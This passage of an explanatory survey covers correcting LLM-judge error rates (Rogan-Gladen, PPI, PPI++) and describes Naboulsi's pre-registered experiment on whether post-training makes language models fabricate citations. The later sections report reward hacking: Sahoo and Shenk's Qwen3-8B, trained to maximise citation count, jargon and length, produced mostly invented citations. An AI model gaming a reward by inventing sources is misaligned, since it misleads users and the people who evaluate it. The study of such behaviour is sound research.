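Suppose the judge from the first section, which had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% on 30 faulty and 120 sound citations, flags 260 of 1,000 new ones. With those 150 citations as the calibration set, the corrected rate is

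(0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.80 = 20%

The interval has to include the uncertainty about the judge. Lee and colleagues use the variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where p is the share flagged among the n new citations, r is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty citations in the calibration set. They first add one right and one wrong verdict to each of the two calibration groups, and about two flagged and two passed citations to the new data. This prevents a judge that made no mistakes in a small sample from counting as perfect. With a further small shift of the center, the 95% interval for the example is 12.8% to 27.5%.

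About 60% of that variance comes from the specificity estimate, 17% from the sensitivity estimate and 23% from the 1,000 new citations. Even an unlimited number of new citations would reduce the margin of error only from 7.3 to 6.4 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips sensitivity and specificity and subtracts the judge's average error. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses

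corrected rate = judge's rate on new citations − (judge's rate − human rate, both on the calibration set)

In the calibration set, the judge flagged 39 of 150 citations (26%) and people labelled 30 as faulty (20%), so the correction is 6 points and the result is again 20%. A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight the judge deserves:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on new citations − judge's rate on the calibration set)

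With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge. The best λ for the example is about 0.58.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | 26% | 23.4% to 28.8% |
| 150 human labels alone | 20% | 14.4% to 27.1% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20% | 12.8% to 27.5% |
| PPI | 20% | 14.3% to 25.7% |
| PPI++ | 20% | 15.3% to 24.7% |

The raw verdicts give the narrowest interval and the only one that excludes 20%. The Rogan-Gladen interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone, even though it also uses the judge's 1,000 verdicts, because the estimator uses the calibration set only to measure the judge and does not use the 20% fault rate found in that set. PPI also uses that rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples,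 and that PPI++ with the best λ does as well as any method can with yes-or-no verdicts. Their proofs assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the citations under study.

PPI can give the wrong rate when that assumption fails. Suppose researchers enrich the calibration set so that 50 of 100 citations are faulty. The same judge would flag 45 of those and 5 of the sound ones, or 50 in total. Its 5 misses and 5 false alarms cancel, so PPI makes no correction and leaves the rate at 26%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator still gives 20%, because enrichment doesn't change sensitivity or specificity if the added faults are as hard to spot as ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Weighting the labelled citations back to their natural proportions would also correct the PPI estimate.

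### A weak judge

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo has a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 68%, which give a J of 0.21. A one-point error in the observed rate therefore becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate. PPI++ works better with a judge this weak, because λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels.

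The Rogan-Gladen estimator fails when a judge flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers had confirmed 23 distinct defects. With an observed rate of zero, the estimator's numerator is specificity − 1, which is zero or negative, so the corrected rate can't be positive whatever the judge's sensitivity. PPI would return the human rate, but the judge would contribute nothing to it. The check's underlying model noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the software that issued the verdict didn't use those notes. Calibration therefore has to cover the whole checking procedure, including the software around the model.

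If a weak judge flags at least some cases, its measured rate can be corrected, but the result is very uncertain. For example, if the judge flagged 10% of conversations with a sensitivity of about 20%, the true rate would be 50% at perfect specificity and 33% at 95% specificity. Zhang and colleagues did not measure specificity and present these figures only as an illustration.

### Few human labels

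When faults are rare, the correction subtracts the judge's false alarm rate from a flagged rate that is only slightly larger. If 2% of citations are faulty, the judge from the first example flags 6.7% of all citations, and about 5 percentage points of that are false alarms. If researchers estimate the judge's specificity from 100 sound citations and find 5 false alarms, the actual false alarm rate could be from about 2% to 11%. The corrected rate could then be as high as 5% or fall below zero.

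In Ravikumar's study, the judge classed between 0.6% and 2.7% of four models' film recommendations as non-existent, and the Rogan-Gladen correction pushed three of the four rates below zero. The published error rates imply that the judge wrongly flagged one of the 40 real films in the sample, a false alarm rate of 2.5%, which is enough to make any observed rate below 2.5% negative after correction. Ravikumar attributes the negative rates to having only three non-existent films among the human labels, but more of those wouldn't have helped, because the sample needed several hundred more real films.

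PPI can fail less visibly. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition and sets 15 as the minimum. If the true rate were 2%, 30 random labels would show no disagreement with the same judge about 21% of the time, and PPI would then leave the estimated rate at 6.7%. When agreement is perfect, Arawjo suggests adding one artificial miss and one artificial false alarm for each condition, which widens the interval but can't reveal the bias. Thirty labels may be enough for rating essay quality, but they are far too few for measuring rare fabrications.

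Labels that researchers have already used to improve the judge's prompt don't count towards the total. The judge will do better on those items than on new ones, so the correction will be too small.

### Errors that do not transfer

Both methods assume that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the new citations as on the calibration set. Sharing one calibration set between models can break this assumption. For the two models with observed rates of 22% and 30%, separate calibration gives the right answer:

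A: (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 20%

B: (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 20%

Calibrating on an even mixture of both models' citations gives a specificity of 90% and a J of 0.80. Correcting with these values gives rates of 15% and 25%, which increases the false difference from 8 points to 10.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that shared calibration always magnifies such mismatches by a factor of 1/J. In its simulations, a large enough gap between models made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one. It also reports tests of two judges on exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

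| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma's answers | J for Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In one biology comparison with shared calibration, the estimated difference in accuracy was confidently negative, although the true difference was positive. The paper recommends checking J for each model before sharing a calibration set, but warns that similar values are necessary, not sufficient. For example, if the judge has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for one model and the reverse for the other, J is 0.70 for both, but at a true rate of 20% the judge would report 34% for the first and 24% for the second.

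Calibrating on a public benchmark is even riskier. In the five-judge study by Goo and colleagues, three of the judges had specificities of 25% to 46% on SciFact. At those rates they would have flagged more than half of any collection, yet none flagged more than about 18% of the citations that the models wrote. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a corrected rate of −124% with GPT-4o's figures and −260% with DeBERTa's.

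Results like these at least show that the calibration doesn't apply, but a milder mismatch would go unnoticed. If a judge's specificity were 85% on a benchmark and 95% in use, the judge would report a true rate of 20% as 22%, and correcting with the benchmark figure would give a plausible 9%. The only reliable remedy is to label a random sample of the citations under study.

### More human labels or more judges

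Researchers with money left over could buy more human labels, more judges or more verdicts from the judge they have. The table compares these options for the 20% example, using PPI++ and starting from 150 labels, one judge and 1,000 new citations.

| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.7 points |
| 10,000 new citations instead of 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| Three judges voting, partly shared errors | 3.9 points |
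| 300 human labels instead of 150 | 3.5 points |
| Three judges voting, independent errors | 3.3 points |

The third row assumes that all three judges are wrong together on 4% of citations and that their other errors are independent. Their errors then have a correlation of about 0.38, close to the average in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Two extra judges are still worth adding if they cost much less than 150 human labels, but only because the study already has human labels to correct the remaining error. Without those labels, a vote of the three judges would give an estimate of 23%, and an unlimited number of such judges would only lower it to 22.4%, because voting can't remove the errors they share. Similarly, averaging the ratings of the six models that scored the students' essays left a false difference between topics. After correction with human ratings for 30 essays per topic,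 the test found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

The value of a judge depends on its correlation with the human labels. Arawjo expresses it as an effective number of labels:

effective labels = labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all items)]

where ρ is that correlation. In the example ρ² is 0.53, so the 150 labels are worth about 279. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2. Many judges fall short of that. In the real data sets behind the study's tests, ρ² ranged from about 0.01 for predicting a conference's decisions on papers to 0.67 for ratings of app reviews.

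Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrections restored the intended rate of false positives but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. That increase appears to be relative to uncorrected tests, which detect more effects partly because they don't correct for the judge's errors. Arawjo reports that PPI detects more real effects than tests on the human labels alone, which is compatible with Baumann and colleagues' result because the baseline is different.

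It also matters which citations people label. The Rogan-Gladen variance is smallest when the ratio of sound to faulty citations in the calibration set is

(1 − r)√(Sp(1 − Sp)) : r√(Se(1 − Se))

At a true rate of 2%, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the best ratio of sound to faulty citations in the calibration set is about 36 to 1. A random sample would have a ratio of 49 to 1, which is almost as good. Adding faulty citations until they make up half the set would make the part of the margin of error that comes from calibration nearly 40% wider for the same number of labels. It would give a much better estimate of the judge's sensitivity, but when fabrications are rare, the estimate of their rate depends mostly on how often the judge flags sound citations.

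## A pre-registered experiment followed through its judge's errors

Most studies publish one set of verdicts, so readers can't see how the judge's mistakes affected the results. Naboulsi reports the main results of *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* both with and without a large correction. The experiment tests whether the training that turns a language model into an assistant also leads it to invent sources. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what it is meant to measure. A model that is rewarded for citing sources could learn to cite them whether or not they exist.

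Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and statistical tests in May 2026, before generating the answers. Pre-registration makes it harder for a researcher to choose a hypothesis or a test to fit the results.

### Questions, models and prompts

The 900 questions are split equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known works, such as much-cited Supreme Court decisions, and 100 are about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations. The other 100 are unanswerable because Naboulsi constructed them so that no real work matches them.

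The models are Tülu 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Naboulsi used checkpoints, or saved versions, from four stages of each model's training. The first, the base model, was trained only to continue text. The second was also trained on example answers, and the third on comparisons between better and worse answers as well. The fourth is the finished release. The last three count as post-trained.

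Each of the twelve checkpoints answered 900 questions under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. The first prompt was the bare question. The second asked for at least two academic citations in a standard format, including a venue or DOI. The third included a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than citing a wrong source. The fourth asked for at least three substantive paragraphs and didn't mention sources, to separate the effect of requesting citations from that of requesting a longer answer.

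### From citation to verdict

A language model extracted 40,840 citations from these answers. The database check accepted 8,860 of them as real, and under the registered rule, a judge with web search examined only the other 31,980. If the judge called a citation real or fabricated, that verdict replaced the database label. If it couldn't decide, the database label stood.

The rule for undecided citations had a considerable effect. Naboulsi calls the judge's instructions conservative because they reserve "fabricated" for citations with positive evidence against them. But the judge left about 4,360 citations undecided, and the published totals imply that about 2,800 of these still counted as fabricated because of their database label. Those 2,800 make up about 15% of the citations counted as fabricated in the final results.

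An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations does, and as clean if it cites nothing. The main analysis leaves out 355 answers that cited only unverifiable sources. Naboulsi had planned to count unsupported attributions too, but the judge was instructed not to assess whether a source supported the claim, so the experiment measures only fabricated attributions.

### What asking for citations did

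In Naboulsi's regression, asking for citations raised the fabrication rate per answer from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, and the difference was at least 42 points in each field. In the raw counts, the rate for post-trained models rose less, from 39.5% to 68.9%.

The request for three paragraphs produced a modelled rate of 45%, about 28 points below the request for citations, so asking for longer answers can't explain most of the rise. Naboulsi had decided in advance that a gap of at least five points would support the hypothesis and a gap of five points the other way would count against it. No result could have counted against the hypothesis under the first draft of this rule, which Naboulsi rewrote after two critical reviews.

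Part of the rise comes from the number of citations. The table pools all twelve checkpoints, and its last column is a rough calculation from the published rates.

| Prompt | Answers that cite | Citations per citing answer | Fabrication rate, all answers | Fabrication rate, citing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 68% | 1.3 | 34% | 49% |
| Asks for two citations | 67% | 2.2 | 52% | 78% |
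| Permits uncertainty | 32% | 1.4 | 11% | 35% |
| Asks for three paragraphs | 70% | 1.4 | 37% | 53% |

The request for citations didn't increase the share of answers that cited something, but those answers contained more citations, and each extra one could be invented. If every citation carried an independent risk, going from 1.3 to 2.2 citations per citing answer would raise the share of those answers with an invented citation from 49% to about 69%. That increase of about 20 points is two thirds of the actual rise. The extra citations probably contributed less than this, because citations in the same answer tend to be all real or all invented. In a later analysis of fifteen checkpoints, adjusting for the number of citations greatly reduced the difference between base and post-trained models, but it remained significant.

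About two thirds of the answers to the bare question contained a citation the prompt hadn't requested. This is evidence against the conclusion in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* that models fabricate only when asked to cite, although questions built around particular works may lead to more citations than ordinary questions do. Davis and Mahmoud (2026) found in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references in Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, but their sample was only 36 documents.

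### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on obscure works. The modelled rate for obscure works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but the increase was not significantly steeper than for well-known works.

The timing of the increase also fits poorly with the reward-hacking explanation. In the smaller Tülu model, the raw rate rose from 9% to 36% after training on example answers, to 51% after training on comparisons, and to 53% in the finished model. More than half of the rise came from training on example answers, which uses no reward, although those answers may have come from models trained with one.

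The registration had listed 23 checkpoints, but Naboulsi noticed only after this null result that just twelve had run. Three more then ran under a rule fixed before they produced any answers: a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 72B. With fifteen checkpoints, the prediction failed again, and fabrication now rose slightly less steeply for obscure works than for well-known ones. The main result for post-trained models barely changed, with fabrication rising from 35.2% to 74.9%.

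The claim that asking for citations lowers fabrication in base models didn't survive. The raw rates show why.

| Base model | Bare question | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

When the prompt asked for sources, Qwen's base model responded much as post-trained models do, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. The other three base models mostly stopped citing anything. Including Qwen's reduced the modelled fall in base models from 8.3 points to 1.8.

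### Two checks of the judge

Naboulsi first checked the judge on 50 citations from a pilot study. The software, using the judge, matched the human labels on 48 of them, or 96%, above the registered minimum of 90%. But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so a program that labels every citation real would have scored 88%. The four-citation difference between the two is not significant (p = 0.125). That p-value also implies that the software detected four of the six fabrications and flagged no real citations. With so few fabrications, its sensitivity could be from about 30% to 90%.

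The next check used 150 citations from the main experiment, with fabrications deliberately overrepresented. After weighting, the judge's verdicts matched the human labels on 71.9% of citations, compared with 54.6% for always answering "real", a clearly significant difference. The fall from 96% in the pilot to 71.9% doesn't show that the judge got worse, because the pilot citations came from a different model and Naboulsi apparently labelled them with the software's evidence already filled in, which may have made agreement more likely.

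The results varied widely with the type of verdict.

| Verdict | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge overruled the database check and said "real" | 43 of 45 |
| Judge said "fabricated" | 48 of 60 |
| Database check said "real", without the judge | 12 of 20 |

The judge's typical mistake was to label a real citation as fabricated, even though it could overrule a stricter check.

These false alarms and the fabrications that the database check missed nearly cancelled out. The share of real citations was about 55% according to the weighted human labels and 56% according to the software's original verdicts. Despite this close match, the errors could still distort a comparison between prompts.

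### A missed error that shrank the effect

Eight of the 20 sampled citations that the database check had accepted were fabricated (40%, Wilson interval 22% to 61%). The rate in the pilot was about 4%, and Naboulsi had committed to recording a formal amendment if the rate exceeded 8%.

Naboulsi then ran the judge on all 6,852 accepted citations in answers that still counted as clean. It classified 1,836 of them as fabricated, which changed 1,458 answers from clean to fabricated. The correction affected the two prompts in the length comparison very differently.

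| Post-trained models | Original verdicts | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for citations | 57.3% | 73.8% |
| Asked for three paragraphs | 44.7% | 45.4% |
| Difference | 12.6 points | 28.4 points |

(The 73.8% differs slightly from the 73.7% above because this comparison weights the questions differently.)

The database check missed fabrications under both prompts, but far more when the prompt requested citations. It lowered the measured fabrication rate by 16.5 points under that prompt and by less than a point under the other. This differential error made the measured gap between the prompts less than half the corrected gap.

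Naboulsi points out that, of the answers that cited something, 26.4% were at risk of a missed fabrication when the prompt requested citations, compared with 14.6% when it requested length. This can't fully explain the results, because the first share is less than twice the second, while the changes in the fabrication rate differ by a factor of about 20. The accepted citations must also have been much less reliable when the prompt requested them. Naboulsi suggests that borrowed identifiers may be one cause, but did not test this. The prompt asked for a venue or DOI, and if a model attaches a real DOI to an invented paper, the database check may find a match.

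The corrected figure is also inexact, because the correction covered only missed fabrications and so could raise the rates but never lower them. If a fifth of the "fabricated" verdicts are wrong, as the hand check suggests, then the software wrongly flags about one real citation in six, and an answer with two real citations has about a 30% chance of being counted as fabricated. False alarms are therefore more likely in answers with more citations, which could exaggerate the contrast.

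A rough calculation suggests that this matters less than the missed fabrications did. If the software flagged 30% of clean answers after a request for citations and between 10% and 20% after a request for length, and no longer missed any fabrications, the true contrast would be between 23 and 31 points.

### A judge that changed partway through

The 31,980 verdicts have no time stamps, but the software saved them in order. Naboulsi divided them into three periods based on how much checking the judge reported.

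| Verdicts | No checking reported | Real | Fabricated | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Next 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Last 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The mix of models, questions and prompts was nearly the same in all three periods, so the judge must have changed. The rise in "fabricated" verdicts was even larger among the citations the judge did check, so skipped checks don't explain it. Checking recovered in the last period, but the share of "fabricated" verdicts stayed at about 50%.

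Naboulsi concludes that the judge's threshold moved and never moved back, but the other columns suggest two different changes. In the middle period, "fabricated" verdicts mostly replaced "real" ones. By the last period, the share of "real" verdicts had largely recovered, and "fabricated" verdicts had replaced "unverifiable" ones instead.

To compare the judge's verdicts with its earlier ones, Naboulsi had it grade 500 citations again with identical prompts, 250 from each of the first two periods. About one verdict in six changed. Regrading the same first-period citations raised the number judged fabricated from 83 to 111. This increase of 11 percentage points is most of the 13-point drift. Of these changes, 29 were from "unverifiable" to "fabricated", and only four were between "real" and "fabricated" in either direction.

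The judge's instructions allow this kind of drift. They define a citation as fabricated if no matching work exists anywhere on the open web, but the judge is also supposed to answer "unverifiable" when it finds no evidence either way, so a search that finds nothing could justify either verdict. Many of these changes had no effect on the results, because nearly two thirds of the undecided citations counted as fabricated anyway.

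### Testing whether the drift favored one prompt

To test whether the judge's strictness had changed more for some prompts than for others, Naboulsi added regression terms that let each prompt's effect differ between periods. These terms did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.12), and neither did similar terms for the training stage (p = 0.83). Naboulsi also reports that the test for prompts had given p = 0.04 when judging was only partly complete.

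Another test replaced the three periods with the amount of checking behind each verdict, and its result was significant (p = 0.000025). Nearly all of the effect came from the prompt that permitted uncertainty. The result is hard to interpret because the judge checks more when a citation is hard to find, so the amount of checking partly depends on the citation.

In the repeat grading, the share of verdicts that changed did not differ significantly between prompts, but each prompt had only about 62 citations per period. In the first period, 23.8% of verdicts changed for the citation prompt and 11.3% for the length prompt. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 26 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a very large one.

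All of these tests detect only changes over time, so they would miss a judge that was stricter with one prompt throughout. Finding a constant bias requires human labels for each prompt, and 150 labels give fewer than 40 per prompt. The database check was consistently too lenient with requested citations, which no drift test would have revealed. Naboulsi found the problem by checking 20 accepted citations by hand.

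### How far the result extends

Naboulsi alone labelled every citation in the hand checks, so there is no kappa between annotators, and another person might have distinguished wrong details from invented sources differently. The experiment also used only one judge, which had no access to CourtListener and often settled legal citations after a single look-up. That may confirm that a case exists without exposing a wrong reference. Naboulsi therefore warns that the results may undercount legal fabrications.

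The checkpoints are open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and larger or newer models may behave differently. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found that when several sizes of a developer's models were tested, the smallest supplied the fewest verifiable references. In Naboulsi's pilot, which used a single Claude Haiku model, the request for length led to slightly more fabrication than the request for citations, the reverse of the main result.

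Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary obedience would explain the main result equally well, because a model that tries to supply two citations but can recall only one may invent the other.

To show that a careless reward could favor fabrication, Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on the number and format of citations and on how plausible their authors and venues looked. It scored the finished OLMo model's answers above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so it evidently rewarded quantity. However, its training labels seem to have been whether Tülu's answers came from base or post-trained checkpoints. If so, its scores mainly reflect that post-trained models cite more, and are little evidence of what people or real reward models prefer.

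Studies of actual preferences disagree about whether people prefer more citations. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analyzed about 12,000 votes by users of chatbots with web search and found that they tended to prefer answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compared answers to scientific questions, voters favored citations that supported the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 of those comparisons and found that the researchers preferred fewer citations but more varied sources. They also had four language models judge the same pairs, and the only one trained as a reward model had the strongest preference for fewer citations. Basing a reward on ordinary users' votes might therefore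 encourage padding, which researchers' votes might discourage.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B to maximize a score based on citation count, legal jargon and length. After training, 89.3% of its citations were implausible inventions, many of them distorted names of landmark cases. Changing the reward is closer to a causal test than comparing checkpoints, but this reward combined three features, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding citations.
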